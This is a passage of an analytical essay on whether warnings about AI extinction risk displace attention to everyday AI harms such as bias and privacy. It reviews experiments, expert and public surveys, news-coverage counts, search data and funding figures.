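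Jedlička slightly overstates his case. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk has a zigzag line for local recoveries, and she mentions citizens resisting surveillance. But in her account, governments respond with more surveillance. Resistance has sometimes worked better in the past, and neither author can say whether resistance to AI would succeed. If lost jobs and biased decisions led voters to demand strict rules for AI companies, these everyday harms could even reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

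Jedlička also argues that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause upheaval, much as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to. This complicates the case for warning people about catastrophe, since the warnings would help change society, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

Even if Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is correct, it supports work on some everyday harms much more than others. She notes that not all social risks have existential implications, and she built her 2040 scenario from those that could affect whole systems. Discriminatory profiling worsens inequality in that scenario, but a cyberattack triggers the collapse, and such an attack could happen even in a society with perfectly fair algorithms. A funder interested only in preventing collapse might spend everything on power grids and nothing on hospital algorithms. A more secure reason to correct a biased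 hospital algorithm is that patients have a claim to fair treatment, whether or not the bias makes collapse more likely.

The hypothesis doesn't remove competition for researchers either. Kasirzadeh wants them to give the build-up of social risks as much attention as the ways a superintelligence could fail. If their number is fixed, some will have to stop working on superintelligence. She also proposes computer simulations to support the hypothesis, which for now rests on a thought experiment and on comparisons with power cuts, financial crashes and climate change.

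### Agreement for different reasons

Two people can want the same law without settling any of these questions. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure and set aside their disagreement about why it is right. Such agreements suit cases when the measure is urgent and nobody expects to resolve the underlying dispute soon. Stix and Maas credit them with achievements including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

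For AI, they suggest four subjects on which the two communities could work together:

- norms for publishing research that other people could misuse;
- international rules on military AI;
- measures against AI-generated disinformation;
- limits on technology that lets authorities control what people see and believe.

A privacy campaigner and someone concerned about the distant future can vote for the same clause limiting such technology. The campaigner might support it because companies and governments already use the technology to steer people. The other might fear that one generation will use the technology to fix its own values in place permanently.

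Stix and Maas also draw on three historical cases. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists and lawyers set shared standards for genetic engineering and, by some accounts, gave politicians a sounder basis for discussing it. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and arguably lost a chance to interest politicians in developing their field responsibly. Three selected cases can't show that unity produced the successes. The missile scientists also agreed on concrete policy goals, which the two AI communities have not yet done.

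Part of the quarrel comes from misunderstanding. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and so did not see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose warning Etzioni was disputing, had never based his argument on superhuman AI coming soon. Clearer writing could prevent such exchanges, but it would not settle whether people owe more to those alive today than to future generations, or whether they should help the worst off first. Prunkl and Whittlestone think such differences in values may explain part of the divide.

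Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend evaluating a particular risk separately from the politics of risk. A privacy lawyer could then accept evidence that a model helps people make weapons and still object to the influence its developer gains by saying so.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties haven't worked out where their agreement ends. For example, if privacy campaigners and safety researchers jointly won a law that made AI companies keep records for auditors, their alliance might break up when the police asked to search those records for people planning attacks. They also acknowledge that an early agreement can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy, and that the parties may agree on a principle too vague to act on. The Paris summit's call for AI that is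 "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" comes close to being that vague.

A successful alliance can also favour one partner. Bletchley produced a programme of work on frontier AI but only a paragraph on bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation on shared problems, acknowledge that bridging the two agendas might sometimes dilute meaningful governance. They also warn that one side may invoke the other's concerns as cover without changing what it does.

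Even a shared need for accountability doesn't guarantee that the two agendas will be allies. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines automated decisions. They take both current and long-term risks from powerful AI seriously. But in their subtitle they ask people to direct attention away from "longtermist abstractions" and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across most tasks). A safety researcher could support much of what they want for accountability and would still have to reject that request.

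### Conflicts that more attention cannot remove

A bigger budget could pay for both a bias audit and a test of an AI model's weapons-related risks, but it wouldn't resolve the question of whether a company should read its users' conversations.

To catch someone using a chatbot to plan an attack, a company has to examine what its users type. Attackers are so rare that most of the people it flags will probably be innocent. If 100 of a service's 100 million users were planning an attack, a filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. To tell them apart, the company would have to look more closely at what all of them typed, including conversations about illness, debt or an abusive partner.

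The company can limit the intrusion by flagging only a few subjects, restricting which employees may read the conversations and deleting them quickly. Each limit also makes attackers harder to catch. Someone who spreads a dangerous request over many sessions is easy to miss unless the company keeps and connects those sessions. But connecting sessions reveals more about other users, as Li and colleagues warned.

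Monitoring can change what people do even if nobody reads their messages. Kasirzadeh cites studies in which people changed their behaviour because they believed they were being watched. A doctor might avoid asking about a poison, or a journalist about an extremist group. Since she counts surveillance among the harms that weaken society, her accumulative hypothesis gives even people who care only about catastrophe a reason to limit monitoring.

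Privacy and security can also conflict in the mathematics of machine learning. Robust learning withstands interference by an attacker, and private learning keeps a system from revealing the individuals in its data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 proof by Ghazi and colleagues that learning which is both robust and private "is harder than robust or private learning alone". The proof shows that the two protections can't always be combined without added difficulty, but it doesn't measure that difficulty for a present-day chatbot.

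Filters and safety training can also treat some groups worse than others. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, noted that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased models' predictions against marginalised groups. This can happen when a filter is trained on sentences that people have labelled as toxic. If many of the insults mention a minority, the filter may block harmless sentences that mention it too. The filter will also treat a dialect as aggressive if the labellers made that mistake.

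A safeguard against catastrophe could fail in the same way. A filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons, if trained mostly on English, might block a nurse who asks about smallpox vaccination in Tigrinya and miss a dangerous request in the same language. Making the filter stricter would block more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones. Training it on better examples in Tigrinya could reduce both kinds of error, so money can help more here than it can with monitoring. But as long as the filter makes mistakes, someone has to choose how strict it should be, and that choice will do the most harm to people whose language it handles worst.

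Researchers could measure the problem by putting the same harmless questions to a model in several dialects and comparing how often it refuses. They could then repeat the test with dangerous questions, to check that a model with a low refusal rate doesn't also help attackers. Few researchers seem to study safeguards from both perspectives. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against attacks, the subject of about a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who bears the harm.

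Work on interpretability suggests that the agendas can also help each other at this technical level. An autoencoder is a model that turns data into a set of features from which it can rebuild the original. Safety researchers use autoencoders to find recognisable concepts inside other models, and ethics researchers use them to understand bias in what a model has learned. In 2019, Amini and colleagues used such learned features to uncover and reduce bias.

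More recently, ethics researchers have begun to take up ideas from mechanistic interpretability, a part of safety research. In 2025 an AI ethics conference published a mathematical account of mechanistic interpretability's explanations, and other ethics researchers examined how opaque internal features threaten fairness. But ethics researchers have not widely adopted safety's more specialised tools, such as those for tracing a model's internal circuits. Interpretability tools can also mislead both fields. A probe meant to detect truth can detect negation instead, and researchers looking for the feature responsible for bias could make a similar error.

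Access to strong models raises a third conflict. If a model can take over a hardened network, its developer has good reason to offer it only to selected customers. Those customers can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks, but a small hospital outside the group can't, even though it may face attackers with a similar model.

The main alternative is to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Researchers can then test it for bias without asking the developer's permission. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2025 that open weights are probably essential to protect against a company changing its strategy, and Varshney warned in 2024 that even open access may be "colonial" if it costs too much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite both. But people who download a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor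 them or take the model back.

Developers can choose something in between. Whittlestone and Ovadya concluded in 2019 that a developer's choices about what to release, when and to whom affect both the risk of malicious use and the concentration of power. A company might give a model to hospitals and power companies first and to everyone else six months later. That would give defenders a head start, but someone would have to decide which hospitals to include, and the rest would wait six months for the model.

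## Experiments and surveys on what people worry about

If the distraction claim is right, news about AI wiping out humanity should make biased algorithms seem less serious to ordinary readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Warnings of extinction made participants take extinction more seriously but did not consistently change how they saw the harms AI does now.

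### What five headlines about extinction did

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant. One group of participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with its opening lines. A second group read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

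The experiment assigned people to groups at random, so the control group's answers can be used to estimate how the extinction group would have answered without the treatment. An ordinary survey doesn't allow this comparison, because people who read a lot about rogue AI may also follow technology closely or already distrust AI companies. If the extinction group rated bias lower than the control group did, that would mean concern about extinction had displaced concern about bias.

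In Study 1 (February 2024), 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact. In Study 2 (May), they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3 (June), 4,800 Americans answered all three questions.

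The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with reading no headlines. The approximate intervals are calculated from the article's p-values for these changes. Where the article rounds a p-value to 0.00, the table gives the widest interval consistent with that rounding.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
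|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 at widest | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 at widest | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 at widest | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
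| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 at widest | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no headline had any effect, three or four of the 69 tests would probably pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The adjustment in the last column allows for this, but the intervals are unadjusted.

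The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose, but only the rise in Study 1 is still convincing after the adjustment.

One result favours the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. Study 3 had more participants and found a rise of 0.11, with an interval extending down to a fall of about 0.2 points. The designs differed slightly. Each person in Study 2 rated one random immediate harm, while those in Study 3 rated all of them, and only Study 2 included Britons. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.15, so a small loss of concern is possible. The article's title is therefore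 too firm. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction.

Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and rated the impact of both about the same. A University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluded that people are much more worried about present risks. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objected that participants had only called extinction less likely. The objection is fair, since someone can think a house fire is unlikely and still worry about it enough to buy insurance.

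### What the experiments leave open

If a newspaper replaces a story about bias with one about extinction, its readers miss the story about bias. The effects in the table don't capture this loss, because the control group read nothing. A better comparison would be between people who read about extinction and people who read about immediate harms. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the published chart shows that extinction headlines raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as headlines about those harms did. If that is right, the swap would not reduce readers' concern about immediate harms, but the claim is based on averages read from a chart, and the article does not report a test of it.

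Participants also read five headlines once, so the experiments can't show what months of coverage would do. Repeated warnings might slowly change which dangers people think of first, or readers might get used to the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi count misinformation and job losses as immediate harms along with bias, so average worry about immediate harms could stay steady even if worry about bias fell.

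The participants came from an online survey platform and were not acting as lawmakers or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in agenda-setting, funding or regulation. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. This could happen even if no voter's opinion changed.

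When the study was published, Arvind Narayanan, who had argued alongside Lazar and Howard in 2023 that extinction should not dominate the debate, publicly admitted that he had been wrong to worry about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not the reason. He distinguished the worry about individual opinions from the worry about the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had come true. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one informed observer's judgement, and it was not tested against a comparison group.

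The blogger who quoted Narayanan thinks the damage mostly runs the other way, because the Trump administration's hostility to AI ethics has made "safety" a toxic word and officials slower to listen to warnings about extinction. A commenter on the post noted that the study's conclusion covers only one direction, and that news about everyday harms might still reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test this, because one group read only about immediate harms and also rated existential risks.

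### Longer warnings

An hour of argument might change people's views more than five headlines do. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

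About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

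The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the talk, 96% agreed. The study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel pressure to report one. The main gap for the distraction claim is that they did not ask about bias, privacy or any other everyday harm, so although the hour-long talk apparently raised worry about extinction, the results do not show whether worry about those harms changed.

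Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned a more specialised group, 111 AI experts, to read one of four texts. Three warned about powerful technologies, and the fourth was a WIRED article on AI that did not mention existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, but none of the statements concerned everyday harms. His design could test whether warnings distract experts from these harms if it included a few questions on bias and privacy.

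### When people have to choose

People can give every danger the highest score on a rating scale. A question that makes them choose better reflects the position of a committee that has time for only one hearing. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in their first two studies to rank dangers, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

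Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Messages on weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but their results put it fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. With only three messages per theme, wording also mattered. One message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been in the middle of the scale.

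Trippenbach and colleagues are themselves worried about extinction, but think a campaign about jobs and children would be better than one about extinction at getting the public to demand audits and safety tests, which would also reduce catastrophic risk. So they measured what persuades people to act, which can differ from what worries them most. In focus groups, for example, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action.

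The six themes tested did not include bias or privacy, and inequality, the closest to bias, was among the less persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that stories of AI bias, like stories of extinction, may seem abstract and far from daily life. A campaign that took their advice and dropped extinction would probably turn to jobs and children rather than bias or privacy. The test also can't show whether concern about one theme displaces concern about another, because one theme's score can rise only if another's falls.

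Most AI researchers, too, name something other than bias, privacy or extinction as their main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias accounted for 4.5%, privacy 4.0%, alignment and control 4.0%, and existential risk 3.4%.

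O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The same reasoning would apply almost as well to a focus on bias or privacy. Bias and privacy add up to 8.5% of answers, and existential risk together with alignment and control to 7.4%, though the categories overlap slightly. Some "malicious use" answers may also concern catastrophes, since the category covers any deliberate harm. Only 7.6% of the researchers invited responded, and they did so two years before the security incidents of 2026, so today's researchers might answer differently.

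In late 2025, 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* each picked the three risks, out of 24, that they were most concerned would cause harm within five years. If they had picked at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5% of them on average. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%.

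*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also shows that answers depend on how a question is asked. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth when they rated how severe the harm would be, partly because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. The 24 risks are hard to separate into everyday and catastrophic ones. The experts gave every risk on the main list, including discrimination and loss of privacy, at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with practical countermeasures. Catastrophic outcomes could include a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so an expert who picked privacy as a top concern may have had a catastrophe in mind.

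People can agree with a statement, by contrast, without giving anything up. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about 10% of the people he contacted took part.

None of these studies asked people to split a budget after reading about one kind of harm. A researcher could show one random group headlines about AI causing human extinction for several weeks and show another group unrelated news. Both groups would then divide a regulator's 100 inspection hours among bias audits, tests of whether AI models can help with weapons, and inspections unrelated to AI, such as restaurant hygiene checks. If the extinction group gave fewer hours to bias audits than the other group, that would show displacement when people are forced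 to choose. If it took the extra hours for weapons tests from the non-AI inspections instead, the two AI agendas would not be competing.

### What the public says in polls

Whether privacy looks like a major or minor worry depends on the question. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of ways in which AI "could have a negative impact on people's lives", taken from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Respondents could choose several, and researchers and the British public had the same top three concerns: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But when the same researchers had to name their single greatest worry in their own words, only 4.0% wrote about privacy.

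In June 2025, Seismic polled representative samples of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern about losing control of AI was also around 60% in this and other polls. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a 2025 Eurobarometer summary in which 84% of Europeans said that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent. Many people must therefore hold several of these worries at once, which is consistent with the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis as long as they have not reached the limit of how much they can worry.

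In Seismic's survey, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among people's worries. For most people, then, both kinds of AI harm have to compete with these problems for attention before they compete with each other.

### Do the two worries rise together?

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of researchers gives some sign that concerns about catastrophic risk and privacy go together. Of the respondents who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The first group was also more likely to name privacy, by 5% to 2%. If fear of advanced AI crowded out concern about privacy, that group should have named privacy less often.

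The format of the question may explain part of the pattern. Of the researchers who did not think it inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of the others. Since the question asked for only one worry, people who named hype usually could not also name privacy or extinction, even if they worried about those too.

Seismic's survey also identified a group it calls "World Guardians", who worry about extinction, misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and climate change. But Seismic singled this group out partly because its members were unusually concerned about AI, so the group can't show how common this combination of worries is.

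The evidence that the worries rise and fall together over time is weaker. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about losing control of AI held steady across polls, while some polls showed growing concern about job losses and deepfakes. So at least some everyday worries grew without a matching rise in fear of catastrophe. Comparing the 70% of voters who agreed with the extinction statement in 2023 with the 96% at Harvard in 2026 would not show a trend, because the two groups were so different.

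Even a strong correlation would not prove that one worry increases the other. Someone who distrusts technology companies may expect them to misuse personal data and to lose control of their models. A powerful new model or a well-publicised cyberattack could also raise both worries in the same month.

Worry about bias and worry about extinction can be positively correlated across people even if one displaces the other within each person. Rich households spend more than poor ones on both food and holidays, but a household with a fixed income that spends more on holidays has less left for food. Similarly, anxious people might worry more than calm people about both risks, even if each new story about extinction made both groups slightly less worried about bias.

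An experiment can separate these possibilities. The rise in concern about immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first study is consistent with the idea that fear of extinction spills over into other worries about AI. But the rise was smaller in Study 3 and was not statistically significant after the adjustment. And because the control group read nothing, some of the effect may have come from reading any bad news about AI. To isolate the effect of reading about extinction, the comparison group would have to read equally alarming headlines about another AI problem, such as data centres running short of water.

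## Attention in news, searches, parliaments and donations

Experiments on readers don't show what happened to searches, news coverage, hearings and grants after warnings of extinction became common in 2023. People on both sides were asserting that one agenda did or did not distract from the other, and Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the catastrophic risk side, thought hardly anyone had checked. Late that year he collected five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism. He considered each weak, but thought that together they gave some reason to believe that interest in existential risk had not so far reduced attention to everyday harms.

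### Searches and followers after spring 2023

Interest in existential risk surged that spring with the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to warn about AI, and the extinction statement. Grunewald compared Google searches before and after this surge, starting from ChatGPT's launch. He tracked 14 subjects: four topics, five well-known critics of AI's present harms, and five organisations. Searches rose for 11 of them, including algorithmic bias.

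So interest in most of these subjects did not fall in absolute terms. Grunewald put each series on its own scale, so the volumes cannot be compared and it is unknown whether the subjects' share of interest fell. The rise does not rule out displacement, because general excitement about AI could have hidden it.

To separate the two influences, he built a simple statistical model. It treats searches for a subject as the result of interest in existential risk, interest in AI as a whole and other influences, which he assumed to be independent of one another. The table shows six of the 14 subjects. All figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much a series usually varies.

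| Search subject | Estimated effect of one more standard deviation of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Actual change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
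| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |

For the other eight subjects, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald named copyright as the one possible case of distraction among everyday harms, but the interval for AI ethics also lies just below zero. Displacement can occur even while searches for a subject are rising. Searches for copyright grew more than for any other subject, but according to the model they would have grown even more without the interest in extinction.

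The model's results depend on its assumptions, and Grunewald accepted that it was not accurate. If a big copyright lawsuit began in a month when extinction was out of the news, the model would count the coincidence as evidence that attention to extinction suppresses interest in copyright. He also left out privacy. Searches for Emily Bender may be a poor measure of interest in bias, because someone who looks her up after reading her reply to the pause letter may be following the argument about extinction.

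The same doubt applies to Twitter. Critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before it, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. But users can follow one more account without giving anything up, so follower counts are a poor measure of competition for attention.

Grunewald did see some evidence of crowding out at the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. He gave more weight to President Biden's executive order, which addressed bias and privacy at length. His comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Air pollution causes a smaller share of deaths in richer countries than it did three decades ago, even though climate change has become so prominent, but he pointed out that this could have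 happened even if climate change had distracted people from air pollution.

His search data end in 2023, and there seems to be no later analysis of the same kind. A newer one would be useful because the security incidents of 2026 gave people new reasons to search for both subjects.

### What the news covered

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) calls the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI "relatively small". It mentions one long series, Fast and Horvitz's 2017 analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times, which found growing concern about losing control of AI. That concern was therefore growing well before ChatGPT.

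The broadest recent count of both kinds of harm comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI. An article could count under several headings:

| Subject | Share of articles reporting harm |
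|---|---|
| Economic harms, such as lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

In absolute terms, that is about 1,200 articles on existential risk, 2,200 on privacy and 2,100 on discrimination. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on privacy or discrimination, less coverage would have been lost than remained. Jobs and political deception each had far more articles, so they could have displaced more coverage of bias. The totals limit displacement only over the whole period, though. In a month like May 2023, existential risk may have taken up a much larger share of coverage.

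The figures are also imprecise. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. They used the language model GPT-4o to sort the harms and checked its labels against 1,060 examples that two of them labelled by hand. It scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false ones, and about 15% of its labels were plainly wrong. The existential category is also narrower than catastrophic risk. Help with building biological or chemical weapons, for instance, falls under "content safety", with sexual images and hate speech.

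In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted news from the same period and database into different categories. They used 12,385 articles from six countries and the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published risk lists. GPT-4o did much better in this study, scoring 0.90. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20.2% of the American articles, and the share across countries ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel. Privacy and security was the second least common category.

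The American press gave discrimination and AI safety equal attention only if every mention of the failures and limits of AI systems counts as safety coverage. These mentions appeared in 20.0% of articles, but the category mixes dangerous capabilities with ordinary malfunctions. Within it, right-leaning outlets wrote mostly about extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning ones about chatbots whose guardrails break easily.

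The discrimination category has a similar problem, because it counts different complaints together. It appeared in 36.1% of articles from the outlets furthest to the right and 24.9% from those furthest to the left. Right-leaning outlets complained, among other things, that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were unfair to conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turn down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Someone who worries that extinction risk takes attention from biased mortgage decisions would probably not count a story about the founding fathers as attention to that problem.

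Both studies pool almost three years of news into single percentages. They show that existential risk was a minority subject, but not that the share of coverage about bias fell or that existential risk displaced it. Testing this would require counting articles month by month and separating the effect of the warnings from the effects of GPT-4's release, the 2024 elections and the general growth of AI coverage.

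Another possible cause is a general appetite for bad news. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 AI stories from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories stressed risk, exploitation and bias more than the others did, but North American news was also more negative overall. About 33% of its AI stories were negative, compared with 41% of its stories on other subjects. When Piper and Pearman controlled for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. If news becomes more negative over time, stories on bias and extinction could both increase without either affecting the other. Piper and Pearman did not separate these two kinds of story.

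All three data sets end in September or October 2024, so they miss the Hugging Face attack and the wave of coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. That coverage is probably the best test of the distraction claim since 2023, but until someone counts the stories, their effect on coverage of bias is unknown.

### Hearings and committee reports

Parliamentary time is harder to expand than news space, so competition is more plausible here, but the evidence is also thinnest. A good test would code every AI hearing or debate over several years for both kinds of harm, but only partial studies seem to exist.

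Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, came closest to tracking a legislature over time. For *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), it ran a topic analysis on testimony from 28 congressional hearings held that year. According to the group, lawmakers began the year discussing deepfake audio clips and a new federal agency, and ended it examining specific harms and remedies, sector by sector. One would expect the opposite shift if warnings of extinction had pushed present harms off the agenda that year. But the group has an interest in portraying Congress as turning away from a new regulator, and a change in emphasis doesn't show how much time lawmakers spent on bias or privacy.

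*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It studies recurring themes and industry's influence, so it does not measure how much time each danger received. The hearings' titles suggest that other topics also competed for that time. One hearing was about the future of journalism and another about election deepfakes, neither of which is mainly about bias, privacy or catastrophe.

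*Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by American state AI committees with research papers on human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology. Misinformation came up about equally often, in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 13% of the reports, compared with 57% of the papers. The committees wrote mostly about bias, misinformation, overreliance and transparency.

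Catastrophic risk therefore did not dominate these reports. But they cover only one point in time, so they can't show a trend, let alone whether one agenda displaced the other. The committees may also have left weapons to the federal government, much as governments at Bletchley left bias to other forums.

In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed how members of the European Parliament spoke about bias and discrimination in the hearings of a special committee on AI, before the EU passed its AI Act. She found that they discussed the subject, but her study covers only one of the two agendas, so it cannot show whether they compete for attention.

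### Donations

A falling share for everyday harms is most plausible in donations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

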